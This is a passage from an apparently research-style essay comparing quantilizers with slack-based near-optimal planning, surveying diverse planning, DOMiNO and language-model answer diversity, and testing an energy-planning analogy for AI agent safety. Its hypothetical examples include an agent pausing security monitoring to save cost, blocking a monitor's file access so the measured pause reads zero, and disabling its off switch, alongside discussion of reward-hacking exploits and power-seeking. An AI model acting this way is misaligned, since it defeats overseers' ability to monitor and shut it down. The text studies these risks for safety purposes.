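The equivalence has one small exception, which arises when the quantile includes only part of a plan's probability. If the best plan has a base probability of 0.05 and the next best has 0.15, a slack can accept the best plan alone (q = 0.05) or both (q = 0.2). No slack can match a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which uses only 0.05 of the second plan's 0.15.

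A larger difference is in what each rule holds fixed. In the wind-and-solar example, suppose the base distribution makes every amount of solar from 0 to 100 units equally likely. The table shows the resulting q for each slack.

| Slack | q when solar costs 1.02 | q when solar costs 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 |

With a slack of 1%, the planner never pays more than 1% extra, but the limit on hidden cost is twice the base's at the higher price and almost equal to it at the lower one. If the planner fixes q at 0.5 instead, the limit is always twice the base's, but the extra cost can reach 1% at the higher price and only about 0.5% at the lower one.

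A planner who fixes the slack can estimate q as the share of draws that fall within the budget. If 30 of the first 100 do, q is probably between 0.2 and 0.4. If none do, q is probably below 0.03 and may be far smaller. The planner needs 1/q draws on average to find an acceptable plan, so a long search suggests that q is small and the guarantee is weak.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, proves more generally that limiting how far an agent can move from a baseline also limits how much the score can overstate quality, provided the overstatement at each distance has a known bound. A quantilizer restricts that distance directly, because it makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A slack restricts only the score, so the distance depends on how common the acceptable plans are.

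### When the best score is an exploit

Suppose the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a single exploit, with a base probability of 0.0001, scores 1,000. A slack of 10% accepts only scores of 900 or more. Only the exploit qualifies, so q is 0.0001 and the limit on hidden cost is 10,000 times the base's hidden cost. The agent picks the exploit every time, so it reaches that limit if no other plan has a hidden cost.

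A 0.01-quantilizer picks the exploit with probability 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or 1%. Otherwise, it picks an ordinary plan that scores about 99 or more.

A designer who knew about the exploit could allow a much larger slack, but that slack would be far too loose if the exploit did not exist.

| Rule | Share of base accepted, no exploit | Share of base accepted, with exploit | Chance of picking the exploit |
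|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slack | 10% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 90.1% slack | 90.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The quantilizer handles both cases because it uses only how the plans rank by score, so it would behave the same way whether the exploit scored 101 or a million.

With a percentage slack, adding the same cost to every plan can change which plans are acceptable. On the island, a 10% slack sets the budget at €64.9 million, which just excludes the €65 million plan that avoids the ridge. Suppose the modellers add €10 million a year to every plan for the existing grid. The least cost rises to €69 million and the budget to €75.9 million, so the plan that avoids the ridge, now at €75 million, becomes acceptable. The ranking of the plans has not changed, so a quantilizer would choose as before.

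Sriraman and Block apply the same reasoning to reward models. Best-of-N sampling also depends only on the order of the scores, so they measure a reward model's error by how often it puts two answers in the wrong order, rather than by how far its scores are from the true values.

A threshold can still be safe if high scores are common. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* assumes this for an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states must reach it. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent ends up in the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time. The exploit example breaks this assumption because only one plan in 10,000 comes within 10% of the top score.

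Designers can also cap the score if they know the highest value an ordinary plan could reach. With a cap of 100, the exploit only ties with the best ordinary plans. A slack of 10% then accepts every plan that scores 90 or more, and the agent picks the exploit about once in 1,000 draws.

A slack has an advantage over a quantile when good plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 scores above 90 and all the others score below 20. A 0.01-quantilizer picks a poor plan nine times out of ten. A 10% slack accepts only the good plans, but the limit on hidden cost rises to about 1,000 times the hidden cost of the base distribution.

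The limit is a worst case, and the hidden cost can be much lower. On the island with the mistyped cable price, suppose the base distribution makes every feasible mix of wind, gas and cable power equally likely. At the correct price, about 17% of the mixes fall within a 10% slack. At the mistyped price, only about one in 4,300 does, so the limit is about 4,300 times the base distribution's hidden cost.

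The expected hidden cost rises by a factor of only 2.8, from about €26 million to €71 million, because an average mix already buys a lot of power through the cable. A 0.17-quantilizer would still have an expected hidden cost of about €52 million. Quantilizing helps much less against a flaw that affects most plans than against one confined to rare plans.

### How the acceptable share shrinks with more choices

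The near-optimal set can be a tiny part of the base distribution even when the model has no exploit. One example is a cone of feasible plans, with the cheapest plan at the tip and cost rising steadily towards the wide end. Here ε is the permitted extra cost as a share of the gap between the cheapest and most expensive plans. This equals the usual percentage slack if the most expensive plan costs twice as much as the cheapest.

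The plans within ε form a smaller copy of the cone, which is ε times as large in every direction. If planners choose d independent quantities, the small cone has a share of the volume equal to

q = εᵈ.

The table shows how quickly this share falls when ε is 0.05 and every feasible plan is equally likely.

| Independent quantities | Share within the slack | Limit on hidden cost, relative to the base |
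|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 times |
| 2 | 0.25% | 400 times |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 8,000 times |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10 trillion times |

A step in a proof in *Convex Optimization* (2014), a mathematical text on optimisation algorithms, shows that the cone is the extreme case. Moving every plan in any convex feasible set towards the cheapest one, until it is only ε times as far away as before, shrinks the set to a share εᵈ of its original volume. When costs are linear, all the plans in the shrunken set lie within the slack, so the share of the original volume within the slack is at least εᵈ.

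The share of plans within a given ε of the lowest cost depends heavily on how many technologies affect the cost. Suppose ten technologies can each vary independently between zero and a maximum. With an ε of 0.05, about 3 plans in 10 billion fall within the threshold if all ten contribute equally to the cost, compared with 5% if only one affects it.

A planner could avoid a tiny q by fixing q instead of the slack, but would then have to accept expensive plans. On the ten-dimensional cone, a 0.1-quantilizer can select plans that cost up to 79% of the way from the lowest cost to the highest.

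The problem comes from treating every feasible plan as equally likely. Most feasible plans are wasteful, just as most random motor commands are useless to a robot. Engineers would seldom propose such plans, so a much larger share of their proposals might lie within the slack. Energy models do not come with a base distribution of this kind, so planners would have to build one, perhaps from past proposals, and it would reflect the engineers' habits and oversights.

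Efficient sampling can hide how small q is. *ORACLE* notes that, after mapping the near-optimal set, planners can sample it evenly with a method such as hit-and-run. This method starts from a plan in the set, picks a random direction, moves to a random point along that line within the set, and repeats. This approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all feasible values of the mapped quantities. Hit-and-run avoids the trillions of rejected draws, but it does not improve the guarantee. Calculating q, which requires the set's volume, is also impractical beyond about eight quantities.

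An even spread also depends on whether the designer counts actions or states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to a good state. All the others lead to a single corrupt state, where the observed reward is slightly higher. With 100 actions, an agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks at random between the two states ends up there half the time.

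### Why a solver's alternatives have no such guarantee

Modelling to generate alternatives normally optimises in new directions to find plans at the corners of the near-optimal set. In a continuous space, the base distribution gives each exact plan a probability of zero. A solver that returns one of these plans therefore makes it infinitely more likely than it was under the base distribution, and no value of q limits the increase.

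In Carey's proof of this, an adversary assigns all the hidden harm to the one action that the base distribution never takes, so the average harm under that distribution stays at zero however harmful the action is.

Choosing the search directions at random does not solve this, because the solver still returns only corner plans.

Real drawbacks rarely belong to one exact plan, so this may seem too strict. A plan with 49 units of solar probably has much the same drawbacks as one with 50. A planner could therefore treat all the plans close to a corner as equivalent and calculate how likely the base distribution is to produce any of them. But with eight technologies that vary independently, only one plan in 100 million would have every technology within a tenth of its range from a given corner, so the resulting limit is finite but too extreme to be useful.

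The protection has to come from the person who inspects the plans. A planner who sees that an alternative puts turbines on the ridge can reject it, even if engineers would often have proposed it. A quantilizer would not exclude such a plan if it were cheap and common. But inspection fails when the harm does not show in the results or the planner does not recognise it. The quantilizer's guarantee still limits such harms if they are rare in the base distribution.

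Inspecting more plans may not help if they all share the same flaw. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the same problem for an agent that picks at random among high-scoring policies. The agent may have many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, so policies that look different can all get their reward from it. On the island with the mistyped price, a hundred alternatives within the 10% slack would all rely on the cable and differ only in how they supply the last 20 of the 1,000 GWh.

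The paper proposes picking at random among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, with more weight on policies that draw on more states. If few of these states are corrupt, the agent is unlikely to depend mainly on corrupt ones. The paper presents this as a theoretical definition, because the agent would first have to estimate the value of every policy.

Planners could apply the same idea by looking for alternatives that are cheap for different reasons. One plan might depend on a low price for the cable and another on a low price for wind turbines, so that a single wrong figure could not undermine both. For the island, planners would have to look outside the 10% slack to find a plan that does not depend on the cable.

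### Letting a person choose from random plans

Planners can combine human judgement with a quantilizer's guarantee. They draw N plans from the quantilizer and let a person choose one of them.

Hidden costs are never negative, so the hidden cost of the chosen plan is at most the total for all N plans. Each draw has an expected hidden cost of at most 1/q times the base's. It follows that

expected hidden cost of the choice ≤ (N/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

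With N = 10 and q = 0.1, the factor is 100, even if the person always picks the worst plan available. With q = 1, the factor is N, as it is for best-of-N sampling.

In the earlier example with 100 plans, the top-scoring plan has a hidden loss of 1,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top ten. The table shows what happens if the person makes the worst possible choice.

| Plans drawn | Chance that the bad plan appears | Expected hidden loss | Limit from the formula |
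|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 27% | 271 | 300 |
| 10 | 65% | 651 | 1,000 |

A person who picks the plan with the highest score also makes the worst possible choice, because the bad plan scores highest whenever it appears. A person who always recognises the bad plan loses almost nothing, because they would end up with it only if all ten draws were that plan.

Most people would do something in between. Suppose they reject the bad plan if they notice the problem and otherwise choose by score. To do better than a single random draw, they have to notice the problem about 63% of the time with three plans and about 85% of the time with ten, so a longer list requires a more reliable judge.

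A competent person also knows things that the score leaves out. If a fifth of the quantilizer's plans avoid the ridge, a single draw has a 20% chance of avoiding it, while a list of ten draws has an 89% chance of including at least one plan that does. A person who knows about the villagers can then pick that plan.

The formula does not require the draws to be independent, so planners can deliberately vary the list. For example, they could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution and keep the cheapest 100. They could then sort these by share of solar power, split them into ten groups of ten, and show one random plan from each group.

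Each of the original 1,000 draws then has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching the list, so no plan is more than 100 times as likely to appear on the list as in a single draw from the base distribution. This is the same limit as for ten independent draws. The person now sees plans with different amounts of solar, as energy planners want, without any search for extreme plans. Adding even one plan from a solver would remove the guarantee, because the person might choose that plan.

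The guarantee applies only if the person takes a plan from the list unchanged. If one plan needs a road through a northern valley and another needs one through a southern valley, a blend of the two may need both roads, although no plan on the list did. The blended plan may be better, but the formula does not bound its hidden cost.

Asking for more plans also weakens the guarantee, because the limit grows with the average number of plans the person sees. If someone looks through ten lists of ten plans before choosing, the limit rises from 100 to 1,000 times the base's hidden cost. If someone makes linked decisions from separate lists, the factors can multiply, as they do when an agent quantilizes each decision separately.

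The formula, like the guarantee for a single draw, leaves out hidden benefits, such as the local jobs that a more expensive plan might bring. A quantilizer that ranks plans by cost rarely lists such plans, so even the best choice from its list could be worse than an ordinary engineer's proposal.

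## AI methods that return several good plans

AI researchers also have methods for finding several good plans instead of one. They developed most of these for purposes other than safety, such as spotting malware, anticipating business risks or keeping a simulated robot walking after a motor fails. But many use the same basic rule as modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which is to look for different plans that score close to the best.

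### Lists of cheap plans

Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. Each action has a cost, effects, and conditions that must hold beforehand. The cost of a plan is the total cost of its actions.

People want several plans for different reasons. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a business traveller who cares much more about a flight's duration than its price but can't state the exact trade-off. A planner can't work out this person's best trip, so the paper proposes offering a small set of different trips in the hope that one suits. It also mentions security analysts, who want to know which attacks an intruder might attempt, and online services that need a backup unlikely to fail at the same time as the main plan. *Bridging the Gap between Structural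 and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) adds a reason similar to Brill's: some constraints are impractical or impossible to model.

Top-k planning asks for the k cheapest plans. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020), in *Top-Quality Planning*, object that the number k is often arbitrary, and instead ask for every plan whose cost is within a limit. If c* is the least possible cost, the limit can be a multiple of it:

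cost of the plan ≤ (1 + ε) c*.

This condition also defines the near-optimal set in energy planning. A classical plan consists of separate steps, so a planner can often list all the near-optimal plans, but a linear energy model usually has infinitely many.

### Removing near-duplicates

A complete list of plans can still be useless if most of them differ only in the order of their actions. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea describe a small delivery problem with two cities, three lorries, one aeroplane and four packages. It has 6,602,112 optimal plans, each with 20 actions. Half are reorderings of one plan, for example with package 3 loaded before package 4 instead of after it. The rest are reorderings of a second plan, which uses a different lorry in one of the cities. A user who asked for the thousand best plans would see at most two that differ in anything but order.

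Unordered top-quality planning treats two plans as the same if they contain the same actions the same number of times. The planner finds a least-cost plan, then changes the problem so that neither this plan nor any reordering of it counts as a solution. It adds counters for the actions, and a new plan reaches the goal only if it includes an action that the old plan lacked or repeats one more often. The planner solves the changed problem and repeats the process until the next plan would exceed the cost limit. With the limit at 120% of the least cost, this method solved 69% more test problems than a top-k planner set to return a very large number of plans.

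Other rules drop any plan that contains all the actions of another plan plus some unnecessary ones, much as energy planners might disregard equipment that never runs. A planner can also drop plans that return to a situation they have already been in. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) shows that all these rules fit one definition. The user states when one plan makes another redundant, and the planner returns the smallest set for which every plan that meets the quality bound is either in the set or made redundant by a plan in it.

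The user has to choose this rule carefully. *Top-Quality Planning* ignores order because order has no meaning in some applications, but *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) covers cases where part of the order matters. For example, backing up a database before an update protects the data, but the same two actions in reverse order may not.

### Choosing plans that differ

Diverse planning adds a measure of difference. One of the most popular, which planners call stability, compares the actions in two plans:

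similarity = number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in either plan.

The distance between two plans is 1 minus their similarity. A set's diversity can be the average distance between its plans or the distance between the closest two. In *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, Katz and Sohrabi (2020) sort diverse planning problems by whether the user sets a minimum for quality, diversity or both, or asks for the best possible value of either.

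The closest match to MGA is the problem of finding the most diverse set of k plans within a cost limit. *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2022) presented the first planner for this problem. It lists all the plans within the limit, treating reorderings of the same actions as one plan, and then selects the most diverse k. Finding the exact best set is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the plan that contributes most to diversity came close to the best result in the paper's tests.

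However, counting shared actions can overstate how different two plans are. In the delivery problem, the two plans with different lorries share 15 actions, and each has five that the other lacks. Their similarity is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. But the lorries are interchangeable, so the customer would notice no difference. Abdelwahed and colleagues criticise the usual measures for missing such symmetries and propose measures that account for what the actions mean in the application. Similarly, on the Bochum campus, varying the amounts of each technology did not ensure that plans differed in ways people cared about.

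These planners need an explicit model of every action, which few real settings provide. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (Benke, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only a simulator that shows what happens after each action. The method extracts a set of plans from the tree of possibilities it has explored.

### Agents that learn several ways to succeed

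In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Researchers at DeepMind developed DOMiNO, a method that trains several policies at once and rewards them for behaving differently. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, state the problem as follows:

maximise the diversity of the policies, subject to value of each policy ≥ α × value of the best policy.

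With α = 0.9, each policy may earn up to 10% less than the best, so 1 − α corresponds to the slack. One policy maximises only the ordinary reward, and its score is the estimate of the best value.

To measure diversity, DOMiNO records what each policy experiences on average, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. Let ψᵢ (psi) be this list of averages for policy i. The diversity of the set is

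½ × the sum, over all policies i, of the squared distance from ψᵢ to the nearest other ψⱼ.

Each policy therefore gains by moving away from its nearest neighbour. Training gives more weight to the ordinary reward when a policy's score falls below the limit, and more to diversity when the score is above it. Zahavy and colleagues also tried adding reward and diversity with fixed weights, but that version tended to jump between diverse policies that performed badly and good policies with little diversity.

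In one test, a simulated two-legged figure had to stand up. With α = 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways to do so, including standing on both legs, standing on either leg and stamping. A second version of the diversity measure sets a target distance between policies. It pushes policies apart if they are closer than the target and pulls them together if they are further apart. Most MGA methods push each alternative as far as the budget allows, whereas this version stops pushing policies apart once they reach the target distance.

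Zahavy and colleagues then changed the figure's body or surroundings, for example by disabling two joints at intervals. They ran each of the ten policies ten times under the new conditions, chose the one that did best and tested it in 40 more runs. The chosen policy did about as well as a policy trained only for reward after small changes, and received 1.5 to 2 times as much reward after large ones.

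This is good evidence that varied policies can help when conditions change, but the agent needed 100 trial runs to find out which policy still worked. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not where one failed run could do serious damage. The experiment also kept the reward accurate, so it did not test whether variety protects against a flawed reward. That protection is doubtful because DOMiNO's limit works like a percentage slack. If the best policy relies on an exploit with an extreme score, the other policies have to use the exploit too.

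*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), a later method for learning varied and effective behaviour, builds on the same idea. It discusses DOMiNO as a related approach and describes the same switching between reward and diversity.

### How varied language models' answers are

Language models can produce plans in ordinary language, without a formal model or a simulator. A developer can ask the same question many times to get several plans, but recent measurements suggest that this often yields the same answer in slightly different words.

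In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, scoring similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that the effect generally holds across languages.

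Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look alike even when their ideas differ. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one that likened time to a river and one that likened it to a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models included a river. But people are fond of that metaphor too, and neither study compared the models with people.

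*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) did make that comparison. A model with default instructions produced the least varied ideas. Asking it to adopt different personas and reason step by step made its ideas as varied as people's on one measure but not on another. The gap between people and models was about 2.4 to 3.3 times as large when the researchers measured it by average similarity as when they sorted the ideas into categories.

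For plans, the best evidence comes from problems where a program can count the different solutions exactly. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of such problems in five areas, including programming and colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours match. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

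1 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₘ²),

where each q is the share of correct answers that use one particular solution. If a model splits its answers evenly between two solutions, the result is 0.5.

Seven leading models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly on the three easiest levels, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. One small model's correct answers differed 57% of the time, although it solved far fewer problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly every time on 128 colouring problems, yet eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More attempts helped little, as the programming problems had several hundred possible solutions each and 512 attempts found between one and four.

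Training appears to cause part of this. When developers reward a model only for being correct, every correct solution earns the same reward. A solution that starts out slightly more common gets reinforced more often and so becomes even more common. In 14 of 15 comparisons on one small model, this kind of training reduced the variety of correct answers.

A narrow range of answers also limits best-of-N sampling and quantilizers that use a language model as their base distribution. If nearly all the samples are the same plan, choosing among them hardly changes what the agent does.

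### Ways to widen the range

D'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution a model had found, and trained the model on all the stored examples equally often. This increased both accuracy and variety in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Developers who can't retrain a model can combine answers from two different models, which together covered more solutions than either did alone. They can also raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random but sometimes reduces accuracy.

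Rewording the request has a less certain effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became more varied by the study's numerical measures, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

Another technique, verbalized sampling, asks a model to list several answers with an estimated probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a program can then draw one answer according to these probabilities, so unusual answers can still be chosen. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a short plan at a high temperature, then carries it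 out at the normal one. The variety comes from the plans, so the model can still word the final answer carefully.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) concerns models that can state the right probabilities but do not follow them. One of its test prompts includes the statement that the model has produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from its target. An agent that has to quantilize should therefore use an ordinary random number generator to make the draw, rather than leave it to the model.

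Two answers can also describe the same plan in different words. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to give distinct ways to solve a mathematics problem, merge near-duplicates, and return fewer than requested if no more exist. This is similar to removing plans that differ only in the order of their steps, except that the model itself judges what counts as a duplicate.

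### A scheduling agent with three options

An AI agent could use a set of good plans in at least three ways. The example below is invented, and each use is a proposal except where a source is cited.

Suppose an agent schedules a company's overnight computing jobs, which need 1,000 server-hours. The company's own servers provide exactly that at a fixed cost of €1,000 a night, but security monitoring normally uses 100 of those hours. The agent can cover the shortfall by pausing the monitoring at no cost, renting outside servers for €1 an hour, postponing jobs to the next night at an internal charge of €1 an hour, or any combination of these. The proxy objective is total cost, which is lowest when the agent pauses all 100 hours of monitoring.

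### Offering a menu to a person

The agent could show its manager several plans and let the manager choose. A list of the cheapest plans would offer little variety. If the agent plans in whole server-hours, each of the ten cheapest pauses the monitoring for at least 97 hours. A slack of 10% allows 5,151 plans, far too many to read. A search for three very different plans within that slack would return one that relies entirely on pausing, one on renting and one on postponing.

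The manager may know that renting would send customer data outside the company, or that the accounts department needs its figures by morning. These effects have to be listed in the menu because they can't be seen from the totals of €1,000, €1,100 and €1,100. If a quantilizer had drawn the plans, the N/q limit on hidden costs would hold even if the manager chose carelessly, but plans chosen for their diversity have no such guarantee.

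There is some evidence for menus of plans in other settings. *An AI Planning Solution to Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, 2018) reports that IBM piloted a system that generates many plans to explain trends in the news and project what could happen next. An earlier paper, *Scenario Planning for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, 2017), explains that the system groups similar plans and summarises them as scenarios for risk managers. However, the risk managers use the scenarios to think about the future and do not give one to an agent to carry out.

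*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) divided 131 people into two groups and asked them to choose which goals a plan should achieve. A planning system explained which goals conflicted, and one group could question it in ordinary language. An earlier study had found such explanations more effective than none. The 2026 study assigned points to each goal and told participants to maximise the total, so it did not test whether people notice values that the system lacks.

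People can also correct a single plan instead of choosing among several. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit a language model's plan before the agent carried it out. Either method works only if the agent then follows the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines whether agents keep to the planning approach they commit to or fall back to reacting one step at a time.

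### Testing whether a worrying step is necessary

Suppose the agent says it has to pause the monitoring to finish the jobs. The manager can test this claim the way energy planners test whether a technology is indispensable, by using a solver to minimise the hours of paused monitoring, subject to finishing or postponing every job and staying within the budget.

| Slack | Budget | Fewest hours of paused monitoring |
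|---|---|---|
| 0% | €1,000 | 100 |
| 2% | €1,020 | 80 |
| 5% | €1,050 | 50 |
| 10% | €1,100 | 0 |

The agent can keep all the monitoring only if the company spends an extra €100 a night. For each euro less, it has to pause one hour of monitoring. If it could have kept all the monitoring without any extra spending, cost could not have explained why it wanted to pause some, and the manager should have looked for another reason.

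Classical planning offers a way to prove that a step is necessary. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi show how to check that a set contains every plan within a cost limit, by forbidding the plans in the set and using a planner to prove that no other plan meets the limit. A manager could forbid the worrying action instead. If the planner then proves that no remaining plan meets the limit, the action is necessary in that model. Katz and colleagues did not propose this as a safety test, and like the energy planners' test, a proof would cover only the options in the model.

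A language model's failure to find an alternative is much weaker evidence that none exists. In the programming problems above, 512 attempts missed hundreds of valid solutions. The company should therefore run the test with a separate solver where it can, and otherwise ask several different models.

The solver's answer is better used as information than carried out automatically. Minimising the measured pause in monitoring makes that measurement a new proxy objective, which can have its own exploits. An agent might leave the monitoring program running but block its access to the files it should check. The company would then have no protection, although the measured pause would be zero.

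### Checking plans against several objectives

If the company is unsure how to score a schedule, it could write down several possible objectives and keep only the plans that do acceptably well under all of them, much as energy planners intersect near-optimal sets for different weather years. Suppose one objective counts only money, another adds €3 for each hour of paused monitoring, and a third adds €3 for each rented hour. The table shows how far each plan's cost is above the lowest possible cost under each objective.

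| Plan | Money only | Extra charge for pausing | Extra charge for renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause monitoring | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Rent servers | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Postpone jobs | 10% | 0% | 10% |

With a slack of 10%, only postponing the jobs passes all three tests. But the accounts department needs its figures by morning, and none of the candidate objectives gives that department any extra weight. The filter removed the plans with listed drawbacks, but it kept this one because nobody had listed its drawback. Filtering can protect the company against uncertainty about the objectives it has thought of, but it can miss a harm that all of them leave out.

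Suppose the company adds a fourth candidate, with an extra €3 for each postponed hour. Then no plan passes with a slack of 10%, even if the agent combines all three options. With a slack of 11%, one acceptable plan pauses 58 hours of monitoring, rents 21 hours and postpones 21.

Schricker and colleagues' work on the German industrial site supports the basic method, but their scenarios varied prices rather than people's values. Nguyen and colleagues' work on unknown preferences is closer to the filter because they let the importance of each goal vary. However, they aim to give the person a set of plans to choose from, with a good plan for each likely preference. The filter selects plans that are good enough under every preference, so the agent can act without knowing which preference is right.

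Such a plan may be a compromise that nobody wants. The plan with a slack of 11% leaves the company without most of its security monitoring, because a plan can have a limited amount of every drawback and still be acceptable under each candidate objective. If the company considers any pause unacceptable, it should forbid pausing instead of relying on a charge of €3 an hour.

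## The argument from energy planning to AI agents, premise by premise

A menu of different, nearly best plans helps an energy planner because a person can catch something the model left out. The case for treating AI agents the same way rests on five premises:

1. The objective is incomplete in ways a person would notice.
2. Many different plans score nearly as well as the best one, and some of them avoid the harm.
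3. Whatever generates the plans does not favour harmful ones.
4. The person who chooses can tell good plans from bad ones.
5. Whoever carries out the chosen plan follows it as described.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, so the premises are original, as are the comparisons and calculations below that name no source. The argument depends on several conditions, and small chances of failure in each add up. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that a safe plan exists among the near-optimal ones, and the same chance, independently, that the menu of plans is honest, that the choice from it is sound, and that the chosen plan is carried out faithfully. All four then go right only about two times in three.

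### Flaws a person would notice

Least-cost energy plans often have flaws that are easy to see. Lombardi and colleagues mention wind farms crowded into the few windiest places and costly power lines that carry little electricity. Residents can spot the wind farms on a map, and a grid operator can spot the underused lines in a table, even if none of them could have written the missing goal into the model.

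AI objectives are incomplete too. Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits of information a proxy reward contains about the true one. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes is safe only if that number is impractically large. A person's choice between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit. The result does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate people, but an agent that only imitates people can't do what nobody knows how to do, such as cure certain diseases.

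This supports the claim that objectives are incomplete, but a person also has to notice what is missing. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation covers less and less of an agent's work as the agent gains tools. They count the separate respects in which the work can be good or bad. An agent with T tools has at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

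of these. Each tool adds one, because the agent may use it wrongly, and so does each pair of tools that interact, because the agent may combine them wrongly. The share of pairs that interact is α (alpha). If the budget for checks grows more slowly than T², the share that developers can check falls towards zero.

Suppose developers can afford five checks per tool.

| Tools | Share checked if every pair interacts | Share checked if one pair in ten interacts |
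|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |

The decline may matter less than these figures suggest, because the formula counts trivial and dangerous interactions equally and a single test of the finished work can cover many pairs. But Wang and Huang's limit applies to human ratings as well as to automatic scores, so a person who reads a menu of plans adds some checks without closing the gap. Those checks work best for harms that appear where people usually look, such as turbines on a ridge. They work less well for cases like the compiler that was really a table of stored answers, which looked fine until someone opened the file.

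### A safe plan near the top

A solver can test whether some nearly cheapest plan avoids a particular harm, as in the island example. At least one such plan avoids harming the ridge, but every plan the model allows burns gas, so modellers would call gas a must-have.

If the must-have is the dangerous part, a menu of near-optimal plans won't help, because every plan on it includes that feature. A person who sees the same danger in ten otherwise varied plans may even conclude that it is unavoidable. Planners can respond by accepting a higher cost, adding options to the model (such as solar panels on the island), or giving up the project.

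An AI agent's off switch shows how a dangerous feature can become a must-have. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p if nobody interrupts it, and someone will switch it off before it finishes with probability s. An agent that disables the switch succeeds with probability p, and one that leaves it alone succeeds with probability (1 − s)p. With a slack of ε, leaving the switch alone is acceptable only if

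s ≤ ε.

With a slack of 5%, the menu can include plans that leave the switch alone if the chance of shutdown is 2%, but not if it is 10%. These plans are therefore excluded when people are most likely to need the switch. Long tasks make this worse, because a 1% chance of shutdown each day becomes a 63% chance over 100 days. The calculation assumes that nobody notices the disabled switch. If people would notice and stop the agent some other way, the agent gains less by disabling the switch.

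Designers can forbid the agent to touch the switch, just as planners can forbid turbines on the ridge. This works for dangers they have identified. Instrumental convergence is the more general worry that gathering resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

Instrumentally convergent features resemble must-haves, but a must-have appears in every near-optimal plan for one goal, whereas a convergent feature appears in the best plans for most goals. A modeller can test for a must-have by running a solver once. Researchers testing for convergence first have to decide which goals to count, and much of the dispute is about that decision.

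### Power-seeking by agents that do not maximise

Satisficers and quantilizers can settle for less than the best plan, but in one sense this does not make them less likely to seek power, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem concerns retargetable agents, whose choices can shift from one set of outcomes to another when their goal changes.

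Suppose a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a smaller set A, which means that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into part of B. Among all possible rearrangements of the values that any goal gives to the outcomes, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. The theorem covers maximisers, satisficers, agents that take the best of k random options, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even agents that minimise their score.

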